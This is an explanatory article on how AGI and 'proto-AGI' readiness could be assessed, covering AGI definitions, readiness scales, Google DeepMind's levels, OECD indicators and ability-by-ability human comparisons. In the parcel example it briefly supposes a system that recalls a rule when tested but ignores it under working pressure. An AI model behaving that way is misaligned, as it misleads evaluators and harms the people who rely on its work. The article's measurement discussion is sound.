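# Proto-AGI readiness assessments: what they would measure and whether they are scientifically meaningful

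## What a readiness assessment of a near-general AI system would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as people across most or all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on which people and tasks to include and how to measure capability. A readiness assessment is a procedure for judging, from test results, whether a system, its developer or society is prepared for a stated step, such as a product release or a change in the law. A proto-AGI readiness assessment would therefore assess how close an AI system is to human-level general ability, and whether its developer and society are prepared for what follows.

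No established instrument seems to be called a "proto-AGI readiness assessment", but a web search for the phrase leads to proposals with other titles. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, breaks general intelligence into separately tested abilities such as memory, vision and speed. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), by Chojecki, adapts an astronomer's ranking of civilisations by energy use and proposes stages from AAI-0 (software that repeats a fixed routine) to AAI-4 (full AGI). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes comparing a system with a sample of people, one mental ability at a time. All three measure the AI system rather than whether a hospital or a government is prepared for it, though "readiness" can mean either.

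### Three definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, used the term "advanced artificial general intelligence" for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and could replace a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". He did not require them to be conscious or have a humanlike design. He cared whether a machine could take a person's place in running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, because manufacturers could then copy it without twenty years of schooling for each copy. Later discussions have dropped the industrial and military setting. Burnell and colleagues, for example, omit the words "industrial or military" when they quote his definition.

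The usage that spread began separately around 2002, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel asked friends for a less controversial title, and Shane Legg, who later co-wrote the Google DeepMind paper, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel tells the story in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* and adds that he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, contrasts AGI with "narrow AI", meaning programs that show intelligence in one specialised area such as chess or medical diagnosis. As Burnell and colleagues quote it, the book's definition requires some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to "solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts", and the ability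 to learn to solve problems unknown to the system when it was built.

Learning is the new element there. Goertzel also liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists infer because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But he had doubts about the word "general", because no real system will ever be totally general. In a later introduction to the field, Wang and Goertzel described AGI as a general-purpose capability that extends to fundamentally new areas, and left its precise definition for the field to work out.

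OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't specify whether "most" means most occupations, most tasks or most of the wage bill, or whether "humans" means the average worker or the best one, so an assessor would have to decide both before using the definition.

An assessor would need different evidence for each of the three definitions. A system that can do nearly all of today's office and laboratory work unattended, but cannot learn anything after its training ends, might satisfy the charter, at least until the work changed. It would fail the definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book. A system that quickly learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles, but needs a person to restart it every hour, might meet the book's definition and fail the charter's. Whether a system met Gubrud's definition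 would depend on whether an organisation could actually use it in place of a person.

### The label "proto-AGI"

"Proto-AGI" is an informal name for a system that someone judges close to AGI but short of it. It has no agreed technical definition. The education writer Bauschard (2026) used the term as his verdict on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the subtitle of *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, a newsletter post published on 4 September 2026, the day after the model launched amid talk of an "AGI era". He saw a major advance in computer use, rapid learning and sustained reasoning, but no public evidence of robust human-level ability across the full range of life, of open-ended invention, or of superiority at most paid work. His reading of the mixed evidence is reasonable, but another writer could have called the same system a "powerful narrow system" or "AGI", and no rule would have shown either writer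 to be wrong.

Researchers had earlier used the label differently. *From here to AGI*, a 2014 roadmap by Goertzel and Yu, called for "proto-AGI applications" in several areas, including video games, as practical steps towards completing partly built designs for general intelligence. In that usage, "proto-AGI" describes an application's place in a research programme, whereas Bauschard uses it to judge how well a product performs, whatever its designers intended.

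The label is hard to pin down because partial progress towards general intelligence is hard to measure. Goertzel surveyed the field and its measures in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014). He thought tests for a completed AGI might be fairly straightforward, and suggested a robot graduating from university as one, but he called measures of partial progress "more controversial and problematic". A robot that earns its degree has passed his test, but nobody knows whether a robot that passes every written exam and fails every laboratory class is nine-tenths of the way there or has barely begun. Calling a system "near" AGI requires a scale with meaningful distances, which a pass-or-fail test does not provide.

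There may also be no moment when an AI system's abilities equal a person's. Gubrud expected AI to develop "through varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence". Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that "the human level is an arbitrary point". Musser's article also distinguishes how general a system is from how good it is, which the phrase "close to AGI" conflates. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (systems trained to predict text) were barely articulate, yet people could ask them almost anything.

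### Three questions inside one word

Bauschard asks in a single sentence what kind of intelligence has arrived, what it can reliably do and which institutions are prepared for it. The word "readiness" similarly combines how near a system is to generality, whether it is safe to deploy, and whether institutions are prepared for it. These questions need different evidence, and a good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to another.

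How close a system is to generality depends on the system alone, and broad tests of ability are the natural evidence for it. Whether the system is safe to deploy also depends on where it is used, who uses it and what safeguards are in place. A driving system may be fit for the road without being able to discuss history, while a far more general system may be unfit for release. For example, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that in September 2026, within weeks of its claims for Astra, OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Burnell and colleagues regard their tests of mental ability as no substitute for testing a system from end to end in the work it will actually do. Developers' safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to thresholds for particular dangers, also concern the safety of deployment.

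Assessing institutional preparedness requires evidence about laws, staff, budgets and infrastructure, which testing a model cannot provide. UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, for example, helps a country examine its own legal, social, economic, scientific and technical arrangements for AI, as a step towards putting UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics into practice. A country could do well on this assessment without having any advanced models within its borders.

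OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on how well prepared the company and the world were for increasingly capable AI. The company disbanded the team in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, left. He wrote at the time that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading laboratory, nor the world was ready. He also distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time, and anyone assessing institutions would have to specify which they were judging.

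OpenAI still holds that preparation takes time. In *Our principles*, a statement from April 2026, the company's chief executive wrote that society must "contend with each successive level of AI capability" and work out how to absorb it (Altman, 2026). He expected periods in which developers and governments would need to solve serious safety or social problems before work went further. He gave no measure of whether society had caught up with a level. The statement keeps AGI as the company's mission but does not define the term.

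### What a readiness scale needs

NASA's nine technology readiness levels are a working model of a readiness scale. At level 1, researchers have observed and reported the basic principles. At level 3, they have shown by experiment that the critical function works. At level 6, a prototype has performed in a relevant environment, and at level 9, the system has succeeded in actual missions. To move up a level, a team has to produce the evidence that level calls for.

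A rating on the scale also applies only to a particular job in particular surroundings, so "Level 9" is incomplete without both. A pump that has worked for years in Earth orbit does not keep its rating when engineers put it into a lander for a hotter planet, because the earlier flights are no longer evidence about the conditions it will meet.

Machine-learning researchers have adapted the scale. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin et al., 2022) defines levels from 0 to 9, with a review at each. Teams keep a written record of what they have tested and assumed, and reviewers can send a project back to an earlier level. This process suits software whose behaviour depends on data, since a model can pass in the laboratory and fail when its inputs change. *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo,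 2021) addresses the problem that matters most for AGI, which is that a technology can be mature for a narrow version of a job and immature for a broad one. It therefore plots readiness against generality.

A single readiness level for a general system is hard to interpret because the system has no single mission. An assessor can either list uses and rate the system for each, or measure general ability and leave readiness for any given use to another procedure. A statement that a model is at "stage 3 of 4" on the way to AGI does neither unless its author has specified what a system must do to reach stage 3 and what people may do differently once it has. Chojecki addresses the first requirement when he contrasts "narrative ladders" with his own scale, which scores a system on ten axes, including planning, memory and self-revision.

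### The eight parts of an assessment

An assessment has eight parts: construct, tasks, test conditions, human baseline, scoring, aggregation, cut score and decision. Each involves a choice that can change the result. A very simple ability is enough to show how. Suppose that on Monday the supervisor of a parcel depot tells an AI system that parcels with green labels go to bay four unless they are fragile, in which case they go to bay one. On Tuesday the system has to sort parcels. Does it remember the rule? (The numbers in what follows are invented.)

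The construct is the attribute a test is meant to measure, as distinct from the score. "Memory" is too loose a construct here. Burnell and colleagues separate learning, the acquisition of new knowledge, from memory, its maintenance over time. Under their definitions, a system that never learned the rule on Monday has failed at learning, while one that applied it correctly on Monday but lost it by Tuesday has failed at memory. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, instead counts the continual learning of new information as part of memory storage and places the precise recall of stored knowledge, without invented answers, under retrieval. The same mistake with a parcel could therefore count against different abilities in the two frameworks. In this example, the construct is keeping a newly learned rule for one day.

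The assessment also needs a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method that lets people compare systems. The rules in this one must be invented, since a system that already knew a rule from its training data would not need to remember Monday's lesson. The rules must also stay private. In a held-out test, developers keep the items out of training, and ideally out of public view, so that a high score cannot come from having seen the answers. One rule would prove little, so the benchmark should have fifty, taught ten a day for five days, with a check on the day of teaching and another the day after. Some questions should ask for the rule in words and others should present parcels to sort, because Burnell and colleagues warn that quirks of format alone can raise or lower scores. A few should ask about labels that nobody has mentioned, to catch a system that makes up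 a rule instead of reporting that it has none. Burnell and colleagues also want an independent third party to audit the tasks and results.

How the parcel test is set up can decide its outcome. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or within the text they are currently processing. If the assessor opens a fresh session on Tuesday and supplies nothing from Monday, such a model can only guess. If the software around the model has saved Monday's conversation and supplies it again, the model only has to read it. This software, called the harness, provides tools, memory and the format of inputs and outputs during a test, and it can have a very large effect on scores. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's system and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral one, according to Live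 Science.

Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system with its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest. They acknowledge a drawback, which they compare to concluding that a person has become more intelligent when handed a calculator. They also note that a memory test with open internet access is a test of searching. For the depot, the assessor might allow the system's own saved notes and forbid access to the supervisor's original message. A night's delay makes remembering harder for a person but not for idle software, so the assessor would have to fill the time with other work, perhaps several hundred parcels under other rules.

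A human baseline is a specified group of people's results on the same tasks under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, response format and tools as the system. If the system can keep notes, the people can too, and most of them will then do very well. Experienced depot staff would probably do even better, so the same system would look worse compared with them. Suppose that neither the representative sample nor the system can keep notes, and that the median person remembers 70% of the rules they learned the day before.

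The system learns 45 of the 50 rules on the day of teaching and still applies 36 of them correctly a day later. For the construct as stated, the score is 36 out of 45, or 80%, because rules the system never learned can't show whether it retains what it learns. A depot manager who cares only about correctly sorted parcels would rather see the equally correct figure of 36 out of 50, or 72%, which also counts the five rules it failed to learn. Burnell and colleagues would then convert the result into the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms.

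They also require a statement of uncertainty, which changes the conclusion here. If the 45 rules count as independent trials, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 45), or about 6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 68% to 92%. The human median of 70% lies inside that interval, so on this evidence the system may or may not be better than the median person at keeping rules. Generative AI can also give different answers to the same task on different runs, so a careful assessor would repeat the whole exercise.

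Aggregation combines this result with others. Within memory, the assessor might average it with results for remembering facts and events, or fit a statistical model that jointly estimates item difficulty and the system's ability. The choice of method matters more when combining results across abilities. Burnell and colleagues report a cognitive profile, which compares each ability separately with the human baseline. Others prefer a single score. Under a plain average, a system with 95 points on each of nine abilities and 15 on memory gets 87, and a reader who sees only that score would not know that the system forgets its instructions overnight. Chojecki combines his ten axes with a weighted geometric mean, which penalises a very low value more heavily than a plain average does.

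A cut score is the point on a continuous scale that separates a pass from a fail. The depot test could use the human median, but there is no reason in the data to prefer it to the 90th percentile or perfect recall. The assessor has to choose based on how the system will be used, because forgetting one rule in five may be tolerable for parcels but not for drug allergies. The assessor must also decide in advance whether the whole interval has to clear the cut score or only the score itself. Here the score is above 70% but the lower end of its interval is below, so the system passes only if the score alone counts.

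The decision, meaning what someone does with the result, depends on which of the three meanings of readiness is in question. As evidence of nearness to generality, the depot test fills in one entry in a profile and is not enough by itself. For deployment, it covers capability (what a system can do) but not propensity (what it tends to do). A system might recall the green-label rule perfectly whenever a tester asks and still send parcels to the nearest bay when the queue is long. Burnell and colleagues count willingness to take risks and alignment with human values among the propensities that need separate tests. A trial in the depot under ordinary working pressure would give the manager better evidence than any further memory test. Institutional preparedness depends more on the depot than on the system. It includes whether anyone checks which rules the system has stored, who may change them,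 and how quickly a wrong rule can be removed after it has misdirected parcels.

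## Grading systems by breadth and depth of ability

The parcel test grades one ability. To grade a whole system, an assessor also has to decide how many abilities count and how good the system must be at each. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposed a grid for this, with rows for performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and columns for generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). The grid followed the precedent of the levels of driving automation, which gave regulators and carmakers common terms for everything from driver assistance to a car with no driver. A 2026 framework from the same company, by Burnell and colleagues, presents the grid as a first step.

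### Six principles

Morris and colleagues compared nine earlier ideas of AGI, including Turing's imitation game and OpenAI's charter, and drew from them six principles for a usable definition:

1. Judge what a system can do, whatever goes on inside it. It need not think as people do or be conscious, and scientists have no agreed way to measure consciousness anyway.
2. Require both generality and performance. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI because of their breadth. Morris and colleagues answer that breadth is not enough if a model can attempt mathematics but is not reliably correct.
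3. Count cognitive and metacognitive tasks. Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask a person for help. A robot body would make a system more general, but AGI does not require one.
4. Count potential, not deployment. A system that can do a job qualifies even if the law keeps it out of that job.
5. Choose tasks that people value in real life, even where these are harder to score than an exam. Psychologists call this ecological validity.
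6. Define stages along the way as well as the finishing line.

Judging a system by its potential can conflict with judging it by real-life use. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an image generator, as "Expert" because it draws better than most people. They add that it may be only "Competent" in practice, since most users cannot write the instructions that produce its best results. They recommend benchmarks that measure performance in use, and under those DALL-E 2 would get the lower grade.

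### The levels and the models of 2023

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | a calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none |
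| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

The percentiles are ranks among adults who have the skill in question, such as adults who are literate and fluent in English for English writing. A system qualifies for a level in the general column by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, and it may exceed that level on some.

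"Levels of AGI" judged that, as of September 2023, the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but still Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them "Emerging AGI" overall. The paper based these ratings on published descriptions and its authors' experience with the systems, not on a common test. It considered "Competent AGI" the best match for most older definitions, but the labour replacement in OpenAI's charter closer to "Virtuoso AGI", two levels higher.

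Later commentators have mostly repeated the 2023 verdict. Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?* that even the paper's 2025 update rates systems as Emerging AGI rather than Competent AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026) writes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that no public system has reached Competent AGI, but he relies on sources from 2024 and 2025, which are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

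Two other recent assessments use different scales. Shane Legg, who co-wrote the framework, has put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He means an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, so he is comparing it with ordinary people rather than skilled ones. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester called GPT-6 Astra "competent AGI" in September 2026, using the name of the first stage in its own four-stage scheme. Readers could easily mistake that label for Level 2 on the Google DeepMind grid.

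### Autonomy as a separate scale

Morris and colleagues leave autonomy out of the grid and rate it on a separate scale of six levels. At level 0, a person does everything. At levels 1 to 4, the AI is first a tool, then a consultant that people call on when they want it, then an equal collaborator, and then an expert that leads the work while a person guides it. At level 5, it is an agent that works by itself.

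Autonomy is graded on a separate scale because greater ability allows more autonomy but doesn't require it. A driving examiner will still want a car that the candidate has to drive, however good self-driving cars become. A hospital could likewise use a Virtuoso system only as a consultant.

"Levels of AGI" also estimates which abilities "unlock" each level of autonomy. According to the paper, an Expert narrow system or Emerging AGI is likely to work well as a consultant, whereas a full agent will probably need Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence. The paper links the agent level to the risks of misalignment (a system pursuing aims its operators did not intend) and concentration of power.

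### A worked example

A hypothetical system performs at the 99th percentile of skilled adults in mathematics, the 60th in writing and the 20th in learning from experience, and it does equally well on every task within each ability. Its mathematics is rated Virtuoso, its writing Competent and its learning Emerging. Which level should the system as a whole get?

The answer depends on what "most tasks" means, and Morris and colleagues are not quite consistent about this. In the main text, they write that a system that passes the majority of a benchmark at a given level can be presumed to have that level of generality. In a footnote, they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, and mention 90% only as an example. The table applies both readings to three invented task lists.

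| Tasks in mathematics, writing and learning | More than half must pass | At least 90% must pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 1 | Competent AGI | Emerging AGI |
| 6, 2 and 2 | Virtuoso AGI | Emerging AGI |
| 2, 2 and 6 | Emerging AGI | Emerging AGI |

The same system is rated Virtuoso if six of the ten tasks are mathematics, because it then performs at the 99th percentile on most of the list, but only Emerging if six are learning tasks. The rating varies much less under the 90% rule, because the system is rated Emerging AGI whenever learning tasks make up more than a tenth of the list.

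"Levels of AGI" also leaves open whether some tasks, such as metacognitive ones, should be compulsory. It describes the general column as including abilities "like learning new skills", so a compulsory learning test seems the more natural reading. The imagined system would then be rated Emerging AGI, whatever other tasks are on the list.

The choice of which skilled adults to compare the system with matters just as much. Suppose the system is at the 99th percentile in mathematics among adults who passed the subject at school. If the 1% above it include every research mathematician, its percentile among research mathematicians is zero. Its writing is at the 60th percentile among literate, fluent adults but might be at the 15th among people who write for a living. An assessor who compared it with professional writers would find that it passes only one in three items on the shortest list, and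 its rating would drop from Competent to Emerging.

There is no obvious comparison group for learning from experience, because nearly every adult does it. Restricting the sample to "skilled" learners either excludes almost no one or requires the assessor to invent a standard for who counts as skilled.

### Generality in degrees

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to the choice between "narrow" and "general". They argue that generality comes in degrees, and that anyone forecasting a system's effects needs to know how general it is. Above a null value, G.0, they propose five levels:

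- G.1: one task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to close relatives of it.
- G.2: a family of closely related tasks, such as board games.
- G.3: several domains that call on different abilities, for example language, logic and creative work.
- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: every human cognitive task in every domain.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place AlphaGo, the program that plays Go, at G.1 and Waymo's self-driving car at G.2, because driving involves several related tasks. They place both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3. The Google DeepMind grid puts both game-playing and driving systems in its narrow column, so the finer scale captures a real difference that the grid does not show. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings also support the decision to grade autonomy separately, since they give the Waymo car four out of five for autonomy, more than either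 language model.

The objection to the grid's two columns is fair, but it applies less to the idea behind them. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and that range can be any width. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) keeps their rows and adds a "Broad" column between the other two, for a diverse set of tasks across several domains.

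Five levels do not remove the difficulty in the worked example, though. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel require "mastery" or successful operation but set no percentile for either. The imagined system would probably be at G.3 whether or not its learning counted as a success, because mathematics and writing are two different domains. This rating is more stable than the grid's mainly because G.3 requires less. At G.4, the word "majority" again raises the question of how to divide and count the domains of human thought.

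### The OECD's nine separate grades

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation known for its international tests of school pupils, released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They grade AI on a separate five-level scale in each of nine domains, with no overall rating. Level 1 covers long-solved problems, and level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The OECD says more than 50 experts worked on the scales over five years.

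The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates the best systems of November 2024 on nine scales. Language, creativity, vision, and the combined scale for knowledge, learning and memory are at level 3. Social interaction, problem solving, metacognition and critical thinking, manipulation, and robotic intelligence are at level 2. No single system holds all nine ratings, so their average would not describe any existing system. For example, the level 3 example in creativity is AlphaZero, a game-playing program, while large language models are typically at level 2 on that scale.

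Separate scales have a clear advantage for the imagined system. Its weak learning would hold down its grade for knowledge, learning and memory, where level 4 requires a system to learn step by step from interacting with the world. Its language grade would still reflect the quality of its writing, and assessors would not have to decide how much mathematical ability makes up for weak learning.

But the levels within each domain are still somewhat vague. To earn a level, a system must reliably show "most aspects" of that level's description. The experts put language models at level 3 for language even though the models invented facts, reasoned poorly and could not learn as they went along. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* states the rule more strictly, requiring "all aspects" of the ability up to that level. It also acknowledges that some scales compare AI with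 average people and others with experts, and that experts relied on their own judgement where no test existed.

The OECD suggests level 5 on all nine scales as one possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. This is much stricter than Competent AGI, partly because two of the scales concern robots and the handling of objects. A system with no body could count as a superintelligence under Morris and colleagues' definition and still miss the OECD benchmark. The OECD rightly criticises their Superhuman level, "outperforms 100% of humans", as hard to measure in practice, but the OECD's own upper levels also rest largely on experts' estimates.

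The OECD planned to update the ratings for the first time in early 2026, but in mid-2026 the page for its *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project showed no second edition. The page did list a new measure that compares the nine grades with the requirements of different occupations. *The OECD AI exposure measure* finds the smallest gaps between grades and requirements in routine information processing and administrative work, and the largest in jobs that depend on judgement in context, understanding people and taking responsibility. So the separate grades can be useful without a total, although the 2024 ratings are now a historical record.

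### The missing task list

*Levels of AGI* does not list the tasks that a general system must perform. This omission is the framework's most serious weakness, though *Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, a news summary of the paper, mentions it only in passing. Without a list, two assessors can both apply the grid correctly and reach different levels, as the worked example showed.

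Morris and colleagues say they have not settled which tasks make up generality. They decline to propose a benchmark because developing one is complex and should involve many organisations and disciplines. They name the kinds of ability it should cover, including language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, learning and creativity. This list helps with coverage but does not specify how many tasks of each kind to include.

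A short list of tasks would not be enough to show that a system is general. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free 10,000-line program, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Morris and colleagues accept that failing some of these may count against a system, but they doubt that passing all five would prove it general. The cooking task also requires a body, which AGI does not need under their third principle.

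"Levels of AGI" proposes a living benchmark, to which testers keep adding tasks under an agreed procedure, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do. The paper would treat a system that keeps passing most of the tasks, including new ones, as general for practical purposes, on the grounds that any undiscovered failures would be too unusual to matter. Showing that a system is not general is easier, since testers only have to find several tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

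Adding new tasks over time is a good way to keep a test from going stale, because developers cannot tune a model to questions that do not exist yet. But there is still no agreed procedure for choosing the tasks. Testers looking for failures will tend to propose tasks AI does badly, developers will tend to propose tasks it does well, and the grade will depend on the mix. Every grade would also need a date, since a system rated Competent in March could lose the rating in June without having changed. To compare systems from different years, assessors would have to keep some tasks fixed or retest the old systems.

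The OECD starts from abilities instead of tasks. A modern economy contains thousands of distinct work tasks, most of which draw on several abilities, whereas the basic abilities are few enough for policymakers to follow. This makes the choice of what to measure easier to see and debate, but someone still has to choose. The OECD plans to add more abilities, and each one needs tasks to test it. Assessors could draw tasks at random from a record of what adults do in a week, fixing the share of each kind before testing any system. Developers could not then raise a grade by lobbying for more mathematics, but assessors would still have to decide whether an hour of paid work counts for more than an hour of looking after a child.

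## Comparing a system with people, ability by ability

Two frameworks that assess systems by ability rather than by task take their lists of abilities from research on the human mind. Hendrycks and colleagues published one, *A Definition of AGI*, in October 2025, and Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the other in March 2026. Each framework lists ten abilities, but the lists differ, and the frameworks compare systems with different groups of people.

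### A theory of how people differ

*A Definition of AGI* takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which classifies human mental abilities. Psychologists have developed the theory over more than a century using factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining why people's scores on different tests rise and fall together.

For example, suppose a psychologist gives a thousand people four tests: vocabulary, general knowledge, mentally rotating shapes, and imagining how paper will fold. The two verbal tests have a correlation of 0.64, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, and so do the two spatial tests. Each verbal test has a correlation of only 0.32 with each spatial test.

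Two hidden abilities, one verbal and one spatial, would explain this pattern. If each test correlates at 0.8 with the ability it measures, two tests of the same ability should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, as they do. A verbal test and a spatial test should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × r, where r is the correlation between the two abilities. This equals 0.32 when r = 0.5. People with high verbal ability therefore tend to have high spatial ability too, which the psychologist can explain with a more general factor that influences both.

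CHC has the same layers on a larger scale. General ability is at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing are below it, and many narrow abilities such as spatial scanning are at the bottom. The theory is named after three psychologists: Raymond Cattell, who separated reasoning about new problems from acquired knowledge; John Horn, who added further broad abilities; and John Carroll, who reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data for a survey published in 1993.

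Most of the major intelligence tests that clinicians give one-on-one now follow CHC's design, openly or implicitly. *A Definition of AGI* calls CHC the "most empirically validated" model of human intelligence. Kevin McGrew, one of the paper's authors, did much to develop the theory, so he is partly judging his own work, though the paper also refers readers to published criticism of CHC.

Factor analysis can only find abilities that the tests draw on. If a psychologist never gives a music test, no musical ability will appear in the results. An ability that everyone has to the same degree won't appear either, because the method works on differences between people.

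### Ten domains and a total out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as a system that at least matches "a well-educated adult" in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. It tests systems in ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

| Domain | Sample task |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality |
| Reading and writing | Find the battery's warranty period in a product manual |
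| Mathematics | Find the constant that makes an integral equal 1 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback on each attempt |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a novel draft the user shared yesterday |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Describe Napoleon's strategy in South Africa (he never campaigned there) |
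| Visual processing | Pick out the flat pattern that cannot fold into a given cube |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds |

The framework specifies tasks, and anyone can grade a system on them by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Some of the grading rules are exact. To earn the two points for common sense, a system must score above 85% on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, and above 80% on a set of moral judgements, with web search off. There is no partial credit, so a model that scores 84% on PIQA gets zero points, the same as a model that guesses.

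A system earns both science points by getting the top grade in two of three Advanced Placement subjects (physics, chemistry and biology), whose exams American school pupils take for university credit. It earns all three writing points by scoring at least 4 out of 6 for an essay on the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school, provided it has not simply memorised good answers.

Other tasks, such as judging whether a synthetic voice sounds natural, depend more on the grader. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may reach different totals, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement was reasonable. They also recommend rephrasing questions, because companies sometimes train models on material very similar to the tests. This flexibility should help the framework stay useful longer than any fixed dataset, but if different people assessed two models, a gap of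 a few points between the models' scores may come from the graders.

On this scale, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Ten of the thirty points gained were for seeing and hearing, which GPT-4, as tested, could not do. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. The sample tasks for this domain would be easy for a new office assistant, such as recalling the name of someone they met yesterday or formatting a balance sheet to the standard agreed earlier in the week.

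These results are now old. *A Definition of AGI* described a score of 100% as unlikely within a year of publication, and in August 2026 its website still listed only the same two totals. The 57% score is therefore not an estimate for the systems of late 2026, and the zero for memory may also be out of date.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues draw on a broader range of evidence than test scores, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thought. They name eight basic faculties:

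- perception
- generation, which covers producing text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which covers knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, holding back an impulse and switching approach

They add two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, because a system also has to use the basic ones together.

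The framework divides each faculty further. Memory, for example, includes prospective memory, which is remembering to do something at the right time, such as buying milk on reaching the shop. It also includes forgetting, because a system that never discards outdated information will have trouble finding what it needs. Burnell and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure creativity objectively, so they test some of its components, such as the ability to come up with many different ideas, instead of treating it as a separate faculty.

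The assessment has three stages: testing the system, testing a large sample of people, and comparing their results. The parcel test followed these stages for a single ability. Repeating them for every faculty gives a cognitive profile with ten entries.

As in the parcel test, the tasks should be private, varied in format and open to independent audit. Each should also isolate one faculty as far as possible, so that a failure points to a particular weakness. The tasks should range from easy to very hard for people. Easy tasks are needed because AI systems still fail at some things that almost anyone can do.

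Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the better tests for other faculties are fully public, so a model may have seen the questions in training. They conclude that existing benchmarks are not enough to assess AI systems reliably. Nobody could yet carry out the full assessment when the framework was published, and the three profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems.

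### A competition to fill the gaps

Burnell and colleagues launched the framework with a competition on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests. Between 17 March and 16 April 2026, entrants could submit tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition. The $200,000 in prizes was split into two $10,000 awards for each ability and four $25,000 grand prizes. The judges rewarded test designs, so the winning entries are better evidence about how to test these abilities than about how close any model is to AGI.

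One of the grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of metacognition, according to Eros Innovation's press release *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026). The test checks whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, whether the model changes its behaviour when it is unsure, and whether the two are connected. Two of the company's researchers ran it on eight models from four families, with questions in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. They were concerned about models that correctly report being unsure and then go ahead anyway.

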